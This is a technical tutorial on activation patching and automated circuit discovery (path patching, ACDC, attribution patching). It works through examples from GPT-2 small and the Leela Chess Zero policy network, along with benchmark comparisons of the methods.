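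Measuring with probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer, such as head 11.10 of GPT-2 small in the Mary-and-John task. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of −0.027 (two standard deviations below the mean), although the head was detected using logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and neither of the task's known negative heads was detected using probability. They recommend against using probability as the measure for this reason.

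Log probability avoids the problem at the low end, because it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, but it still levels off once the action is nearly certain. It also can't distinguish a component that favours turning left from one that favours moving in general.

KL divergence compares the whole distribution over actions:

KL(clean ‖ patched) = Σ P_clean(a) × ln(P_clean(a) / P_patched(a)),

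where the sum runs over every action *a*. It is 0 when the patched agent's probabilities match the clean agent's exactly, and it grows with any departure, including ones that have nothing to do with left and right. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable choice for finding circuits.

The share of pairs in which the top action flips is the easiest measure to understand, and it describes what the agent would do. But it doesn't count changes that fall short of a flip. A head that moves the logit difference from −4 to −0.5 scores zero, while one that moves it from −0.5 to +0.5 gets a full score. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to searching for one. They also advise always using several measures, since calculating them takes little compute compared with the forward passes.

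### When the agent does something else entirely

Most of this advice comes from language tasks with an obvious pair of answers. An agent usually has more options, and a swap may push it towards an action the researcher isn't tracking.

Suppose the maze agent has seven actions. In the clean run, the logits are 5 for left, 1 for right and 0 for the other five. In the corrupted run, they are 1 for left, 5 for right and 0 for the other five. A swap then produces 2 for left, 0 for right, 6 for staying still and 0 for the other four.

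| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, left minus right | +4 | −4 | +2 | 0.75 |
| Probability of left | 0.951 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.00 |
| Log probability of left | −0.05 | −4.05 | −4.03 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 3.73 | 3.81 | −0.02 |
| Top action | left | right | stay still | none |

After the swap, the agent stands still and is no more likely to turn left than before, even though the logit difference shows a recovery of 0.75. A swap that only scrambles the network can also produce a misleadingly high score. The corrupted agent strongly prefers right, so damage that sets every logit to 0 also brings the logit difference to 0, for a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend checking the two logits separately.

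Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, guard against it by counting a flip between two answers only if their combined probability is at least 0.30. In the example above, the combined probability is 0.02, so the swap wouldn't count. As a check, they patched in random vectors of matching size, and only about 2% of answers flipped under this rule.

Another solution is to compare the action with all its rivals at once. Jenner and colleagues measured the log odds of the best chess move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. By this measure, recovery in the seven-action example is close to 0. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the average change across all the options. In the example, this would give a recovery of 0.18, which is lower than 0.75 but still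 misleading, because the average dilutes the change in the one action whose logit rose. Log odds are therefore safer for an agent with many actions, with the logit difference alongside to show which rival fell relative to the action. A robot that outputs continuous movements needs a different kind of measure.

### Why late swaps always work

The Tic-Tac-Toe swaps at layer 25 were close to the extreme case of swapping the output position's stream after the last layer. That swap gives a recovery of exactly 1 even in a network with random weights, so the recovery is not evidence of how the agent decides. If the network reads its action from several positions, swapping all of them together has the same problem.

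A swap one or two layers before the final layer is nearly certain to succeed, because little computation remains. You et al. excluded output-position sites beyond 90% of the network's depth. The late swaps can show the earliest layer at which swapping works, and where the information was before then.

Thavarasa and Sukumar gave language models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by examples and a number to classify. The donor prompt had a different number, which changed the answer. In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, patching at the number's position flipped the answer in 83% of cases at layer 14, but the effect was gone by layer 20. Patching at the last position worked from around layers 20 to 22, so the information had evidently moved from the number to the end of the prompt.

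To find out what the last position held, they then used a donor with the rule reversed, so that a number above 5 meant "cat". The condition was true in both donor and recipient, but the answers differed. When they patched from this donor between layers 20 and 22, the recipient still answered "dog". From layer 23, patching changed the answer to "cat" 99% of the time. Swaps at the earlier layers therefore transferred whether the condition was true, while later ones transferred the answer.

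With agents too, a successful late swap in the maze might transfer either "the cheese is on the left" or "turn left". To tell these apart, a researcher needs a donor run in which the cheese is on the left but the agent turns right, for example because it was instructed to avoid the cheese.

### Reading a map of layers and positions

The clearest pattern in a map is a handover, in which scores fall at one position as they rise at another. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports one in a language model that has to match names to descriptions. Restoring the clean states of the name tokens recovered 0.93 of the score at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, then 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24. Restoring certain marker tokens recovered less than 0.05 before layer 13 and more than half from layer 16 onward. No other group of tokens recovered more than 0.05 at any layer. Patching the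 names, markers and descriptions together recovered at least 0.86 at every layer, so the sweep probably didn't miss an important position.

A handover doesn't show whether the model moves a finished answer to the last position or computes it there. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) addresses this by asking a model to count forward from a day of the week. At layer 15, patching the last position often transferred the number of days to add without changing the starting day. The starting day seems to arrive later, and the answer appears at around layer 18. Since the number of days and the starting day arrive separately, the model probably combines them at the last position.

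Some zero effects occur only because a swap at the output position came too early, as in the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment, and others follow from the architecture. You et al. note that in one of their models, Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse what earlier layers computed for reading other positions. From layer 23 onwards, patching any position except the final one therefore cannot affect the output.

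A component can get a negative score without opposing the right answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models that have been told not to use a particular word. Patching in the residual stream from a run without the instruction should make the word more likely. When the model had obeyed, it did, by up to 0.38 in probability at layer 27. When the model had disobeyed, the same swap made the word less likely, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. In those cases, the instruction had apparently strengthened the word's representation in the late layers. Averaging the two groups would have partly cancelled both effects, so successes and failures are worth plotting separately.

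Some maps are made by patching several neighbouring layers at once, which makes peaks look stronger. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same MLP layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, patching jointly produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, like the two heads in the toy agent, which needs both. Patching them together also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A peak at layer 16 in a map with five-layer windows is evidence about layers 14 to 18 as a group, and any one of them might contribute little by itself.

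## Worked example: how a chess network picks a move

A chess player can choose a move by looking ahead to the opponent's likely reply and the move to play after that. A player can also choose by recognising a pattern in the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. Both methods can lead to the same move, so the move alone doesn't show which one the player used. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to search for look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines.

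Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that explores possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues turned off the search and studied only the policy network, which takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. A bot that uses only such a network, without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

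The chess network is a 15-layer transformer with one position for each square of the board. The logit for a move depends only on the final residual streams at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, swapping activations at the landing square of a future move should affect the choice of the current move.

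### Filtering the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each is a position with one winning move, along with the best continuation for both sides. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. White's first move neither starts nor ends on h4, but a player who finds that move by looking ahead has to think about a rook on h4.

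Many puzzles don't require this, because a simple pattern reveals the answer. To remove them, the researchers used Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was fairly forced. Finally, they required Leela to give at least 50% to each of the winning player's moves. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

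Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves because a solved puzzle has one correct continuation to look for inside the network, whereas a failed one could involve any of many wrong continuations. The filters also raised, from 47% to 83%, the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

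### Letting a weaker network choose the edits

Each puzzle also needs a corrupted board. For a typical position, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They made one such edit at a time and discarded illegal positions. Then they applied four rules:

1. Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%.
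2. Little Demon 2's log odds for that move must fall by no more than 0.2.
3. The edit must not make the position much better for the player. Such edits often work by offering something more attractive, such as an undefended queen.
4. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the knight puzzle, the chosen edit was on h6. The researchers set the thresholds by checking whether the resulting puzzles looked interesting and did not adjust them to improve the patching results.

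These rules favour mechanisms that Leela has and Little Demon 2 lacks. If an edit barely affects the weaker network, the simple patterns that both networks recognise probably look much the same on the two boards, so patching them has little effect. Look-ahead should respond to the edit, but so might subtler pattern recognition, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2. Because the positions were selected this way, the results can't show how often Leela uses look-ahead in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it always does.

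### From the edited square to the first move

In the main experiment, Jenner and colleagues noised the residual stream one square and one layer at a time and measured how much each swap lowered the log odds of the best move.

In the early layers, the edited square had the largest effect, and in the late layers, the landing square of the first move did. Neither result is surprising, because the two inputs differ only at the edited square, and the network computes the first move's logit partly from its landing square.

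The middle layers are more informative. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the edited square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, averaged only 0.55. In the knight puzzle, the strongest effect therefore moved from h6 to h4, where the rook would give checkmate, and then to g6, where the knight lands.

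The landing square of the second move had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that erasing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse, in which case noising wouldn't detect it.

The swaps show that Leela's choice depends on information stored on the third move's landing square, but not what that information is. The square might matter because it is a weak point near the enemy king, which a network could recognise without representing any future move. The swaps also don't show how the information gets from there to the first move's landing square.

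### One attention weight in 1.5 million

To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Like every head in Leela, it computes 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

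The researchers then ablated this single weight, setting it to zero instead of swapping it. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights, this is precise evidence that information from the third move's square affects the first move. In most puzzles, however, the effect was smaller, so L12H12 can't be the only route. When the first two moves landed on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing this one.

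Another ablation tested whether the network computes the consequences of the third move. Leela has heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves, and the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square. They left the link to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still represent the move. The puzzles tested all continued beyond the third move, and in 60% of them the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The result therefore depends on which piece would stand on the landing square two moves later, which is hard to explain if the square matters only as a weak point.

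### What the probe adds

Jenner and colleagues used a probe to test whether the third move can be predicted from Leela's activations. The probe was given the first move's landing square and predicted the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the probe's accuracy came from what Leela had learned in training.

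The swaps show that the third move's square matters, the ablations show some of the routes that information from that square takes through the network, and the probe shows that the move can be read from the activations. None of the three methods shows how Leela finds the continuation. The study follows only one continuation per puzzle, so it doesn't establish that Leela compares several, as a search program would.

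### Longer continuations and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to continuations of five and seven moves and sorted puzzles by which moves share a landing square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three squares differ.

The mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most in type 112 puzzles, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. No single head had a strong effect in puzzles of type 122 or 123. L12H12 also mattered more when the continuation ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active when it didn't. An average over all puzzles therefore hides several mechanisms. Most of the puzzles that passed Jenner and colleagues' filters are type 112.

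Patching the fifth move's landing square had some effect in most five-move puzzles. The effect was strongest in the 11223 type, where the opponent's second reply captures on the square of the third move, and nearly absent in the 11233 type. Cruz suggests that the network applies the same mechanism at different points in a continuation, because L12H12 often responds to the same pattern of squares whether the pattern begins at the first move or the third, with exceptions such as 12334 puzzles. For the seventh move, patching had little effect, and a probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network.

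The opponent's moves show why probing results should be kept separate from patching results. Probes could decode the landing squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, with high accuracy. But patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the landing squares of the player's own moves. The network may use this information indirectly, or hardly at all.

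Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares possible continuations. He selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and strongly predicted what would follow each. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the third-move square of one continuation often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that both continuations affect the choice. However, the effects were weaker than in the main experiment, and some groups were small, with as few as 36 puzzles. Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

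### Solved in the middle layers, lost in the output

In every puzzle that Jenner and colleagues kept, Leela played the move that look-ahead favors. Their results therefore can't show what happens when look-ahead favors one move and the rest of the network favors another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) found thousands of such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Sandmann and colleagues read a move from every layer with a version of the logit lens, which passes intermediate activations to the network's output stage. To read the move at layer 10, for example, they set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. One rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 12% in the final output. Using filters much like the original ones, they collected 8,648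 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

With so many layers to read from, the right move could sometimes rank first by chance. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last attention sublayer, so in most cases the network lost the solution in the final MLP.

The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The winning move often had a probability below 10% already, so they changed one rule for choosing corrupted boards and required the edit to lower the move's log odds by at least 1.0. The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square again mattered most in the middle layers, and the first move's square mattered most in later layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles used for patching, the effect of patching the third move's square exceeded the 95th percentile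 for random squares. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

They also tested whether look-ahead produced the intermediate solution. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They then removed selected attention weights and counted how often the winning move no longer ranked first at that layer.

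| Attention weights removed | Winning move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The increase from 29.9% to 44.4% shows that head L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, so removing only one head's contribution understates the role of look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. In a substantial share of forgotten puzzles, therefore, look-ahead supports the right move but the network plays a different one.

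A large patching effect shows that a mechanism strongly affects an action's score, but not that it decides which action the agent takes. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the look-ahead weight in L12H12 lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This fall of 1.79 in log odds is about as large as the average effect that Jenner and colleagues found at layer 10, but Leela plays the wrong move with or without the weight. To find out what decides the action, researchers also need to check whether the top action changes and include cases where the agent fails.

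### What overrides the solution

The correct continuation involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers compared the moves favoured at each layer, the late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety and less to attack. They suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play, which usually helps but goes wrong when the best move is a sacrifice.

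Training doesn't reward this mistake. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The positions probably never came up in training, so the network was likely applying a pattern it learned from other positions.

To test the explanation, they changed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

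This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But with the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The change must therefore do more than uncover solutions that a layer had already found, and the network may have solved some of the recovered puzzles because the change pushes it towards attacking moves in general. Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the circuit that implements the preference.

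Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a similar failure in BT4, a later Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They broke the attention and MLP layers into learned features, removed features individually, and measured the effect on each move and on later features. They traced the error to features that put too much weight on a defensive role of the pawn on g2. This is a case study of one position, so it offers a possible mechanism for such errors but no estimate of how common they are.

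## From important components to a circuit

A component's patching score measures its total effect on the action, by every route, so a list of high-scoring components doesn't show which ones feed into which others. A circuit has to include those connections. In the chess network, patching squares showed that the third move's landing square mattered, but finding a route from that square to the first move took further experiments on attention heads.

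### The network as a graph

Every component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so each one has a connection, or edge, to every later one. A researcher can corrupt a single edge, such as the one from a head to a later MLP, by subtracting the head's clean output from the MLP's input and adding the head's corrupted output. The other later components still receive the head's clean output.

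GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). This count treats an attention head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The queries and keys set the head's attention weights, and the values hold the information it moves. Counted the same way, a network with the chess transformer's layers and heads has about 193,000 edges.

As a simple example, an invented maze agent has four components. Heads A and B each output 1 when the cheese is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. MLP C copies A's value, and a later head, D, copies C's. The logit difference, left minus right, is 6D + 2B − 4, so it is +4 in the clean maze (cheese on the left) and −4 in the corrupted one (cheese on the right).

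Noising A, C or D lowers the logit difference by 6, and noising B lowers it by 2. But an agent with different connections could give the same four scores. In one such agent, C reads the cheese's position directly from the input, A feeds into D instead of C, and D outputs 1 only if both A and C do. Denoising A would distinguish the two agents in this case, but testing the connections themselves is more direct.

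### Path patching

Path patching changes what one component sends to another and holds the rest fixed. For the edge from A to C:

1. Run the agent on both inputs and save every component's output.
2. Run the clean input again, but give C an input that contains A's corrupted output. D and the output still receive A's clean output.
3. Let C and everything that depends on it recompute, then read the logit difference.

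In the original agent, corrupting A → C lowers the logit difference from +4 to −2, and corrupting A → D changes nothing. In the rewired agent, the two results are swapped.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the Mary-and-John sentences. They started at the output and worked backwards, taking corrupted values from sentences with three unrelated names. They corrupted each head's direct connection to the logits and found three heads, called name movers, that raise the correct name's score and two that lower it.

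They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found four in layers 7 and 8. These heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Another round of path patching traced the information these four heads use to earlier heads that detect the repetition. From input to output, the circuit detects which name occurs twice, directs attention away from it and copies the other name. Its 26 heads, each at particular token positions, make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

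Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. When two paths share a component, the extended method computes a separate copy of it for each path, so one copy can receive the clean input and the other the corrupted input. Researchers can then list the paths they think matter, corrupt all the others and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

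They applied this to a well-known account of how transformers continue repeated text, for example by completing a second "N" with "athan" after "Nathan" has appeared. One head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" uses these marks to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Allowing more first-layer heads to pass on information about the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%, so the original account included real connections but omitted many others.

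### Deleting edges automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates this search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input. At each component, test the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Replace the edge's value with its corrupted value and run the network. If the measure worsens by less than the threshold, delete the edge, which means leaving it corrupted from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
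4. When no edges are left to test, the surviving ones form the circuit.

In the four-component agent, suppose that only A and B read the input. With the fall in logit difference as the measure and a threshold of 1, ACDC proceeds as follows:

| Edge tested | Fall in logit difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| D → output | 6 | keep |
| C → output | 0 | delete |
| B → output | 2 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | delete |
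| C → D | 6 | keep |
| B → D | 0 | delete |
| A → D | 0 | delete |
| B → C | 0 | delete |
| A → C | 6 | keep |
| input → B | 2 | keep |
| input → A | 6 | keep |

This leaves the chain input → A → C → D → output and a side route through B. With a threshold of 3, ACDC also deletes B → output. B then has no route to the output, so deleting its input does not affect the output, and only the chain remains. Whether B counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on the threshold.

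ACDC usually measures the circuit's KL divergence from the full model. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC is less reliable at finding components that oppose the answer. Deleting one of their edges raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes the edge. On the names task, it missed the two opposing heads when it used logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. The order in which it tested edges also changed the result on one task.

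### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces these passes with an estimate. Let *m*(*z*) be the score when an edge carries the value *z* and the rest of the run starts from the clean input. Changing *z* to its corrupted value *z′* has the effect *m*(*z′*) − *m*(*z*). For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

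*m*(*z′*) ≈ *m*(*z*) + (*z′* − *z*) · ∂*m*/∂*z*,

so the effect is approximately the activation difference times the gradient. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values for every edge. One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, supplies all the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call the version for edges edge attribution patching, or EAP.

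For the edge from B to the output in the invented agent, the activation difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the gradient is 2, so the estimate is −1 × 2 = −2. This estimate is exact because the score depends linearly on B.

The estimate can fail completely when the score levels off. Suppose *m* = 8 × min(*z*, 1) − 4, so the score rises until *z* reaches 1 and then stays flat. If *z* is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching lowers the score from +4 to −4. But the gradient at *z* = 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

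Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. With five steps, the points here are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the gradients are 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 3.2, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 3.2 = −6.4. The true effect is −8, and the estimate approaches it as the number of steps grows.

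In a real network, Hanna and colleagues blend the embeddings of the two inputs, so the same few passes serve every edge. Another version blends the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the cost by the number of layers. For GPT-2 small, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Passes for one pair of inputs |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,491 forward |
| ACDC | up to 32,491 forward |
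| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs, 5 steps | 5 forward, 5 backward |
| EAP-IG, blended activations, 5 steps | 60 forward, 60 backward |

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and plain EAP would score every edge at 0.

The estimates can be poor even where the score doesn't level off. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates matched exact patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and tended to overstate the effects. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. To build a circuit, a method mainly has to rank the important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges it keeps.

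Overlap with a known circuit can be misleading, though. When Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the task depends on. EAP-IG avoided this error. Its estimates for individual edges weren't consistently more accurate than EAP's, but it better identified the few most important ones.

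A newer method, RelP, addresses the gradient problem by treating each nonlinear operation as a linear one fitted to the current input during the backward pass. It therefore needs only one backward pass, where integrated gradients may need ten. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP on the same kind of verb task in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

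### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted. The usual formula is normalised recovery applied to the whole circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For the chain from A through C to D, B's contribution takes its corrupted value of 0, so the logit difference is 6 − 4 = +2. Faithfulness is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75. Adding the route through B raises faithfulness to 1.

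Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, the difference between the circuit's score and the full model's. To test their 26-head circuit, they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the score.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose either of two identical heads is enough to make an agent turn left. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that head from both the circuit and the full agent, the circuit fails and the agent still turns left.

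A circuit is complete if, for every subset *K* of the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit and removing *K* from the full model give similar scores. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. A circuit that left out those backup heads would fail the completeness test.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit is incomplete. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for a test that needs less computation. They remove the whole circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, with 0 as the ideal score.

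Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. If two heads are interchangeable, removing either one alone has no effect, so both would look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that removing each component has an effect once some other set of components has been removed. Every head in their circuit passed this test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

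A circuit can do better than another on one of the three criteria and worse on a different one. A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But its incompleteness was much easier to expose by removing heads at random.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should confuse the model. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives the milk, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the giver instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

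### How the methods compare

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. Its main score, CMD, is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. For the model trained to contain a known circuit, the benchmark instead measures how well a method separates the circuit's edges from the rest, and 1 is best. All the methods below use counterfactual inputs except information flow routes, which doesn't intervene on the network.

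| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
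| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Across all the tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average. Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, gives surprisingly mixed results. It comes first on GPT-2 small but does poorly on Qwen and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. It also scores each edge separately, and those scores can be poor predictors of the effect of corrupting thousands of edges together.

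Three teams in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task tried to improve on these results, and Arad and colleagues report small gains in CMD. Averaging the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask lowered Qwen's CMD on the multiple-choice task to 0.04. A method that scores complete paths reached 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, so success on GPT-2 small may not carry over to other models.

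The averaged method improved more on CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, scoring 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2 small against 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Scores this far above 1 mean that many of the circuits produce a stronger preference for the right name than the full model does. CPR helps find components that support an answer, but CMD is a better guide to how the model behaves.

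Results from 2026 differ on which method is best. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP-IG's. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the accuracy of four language models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to match ACDC. ACDC's extra passes may be worthwhile when a small circuit matters more than a fast search.

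Another line of work scores components in groups. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show that individual scores can badly misrank heads that compensate for one another. When they noised each group in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14, because the backups compensate when the main heads are noised. Holding later components at their clean values, which prevented them from compensating, changed the effects to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the main heads.

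Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when corrupted together. It starts with large sets, to catch joint effects, and gradually shrinks them. On MIB's public test data, they report better CMD scores than Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. JuntaLearner also did better on a measure that subtracts the harm done to other tasks, which helps to separate a circuit for one behaviour from components the model needs in general.

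These rankings depend on faithfulness, which is unstable. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that corrupting the excluded components in a different way can reverse the order of the methods. There may also be no single correct circuit for a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, EAP and a pruning method can each return several good circuits for the same task with little overlap between them.

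### How far this carries over to agents

The names task closely resembles a maze junction. In both, the network chooses between two outputs, and switching from one input in a matched pair to the other reverses the choice. Path patching and ACDC need only a score and a graph, while the gradient methods also need the score to change smoothly, so all of these methods can work on an agent's action logits.

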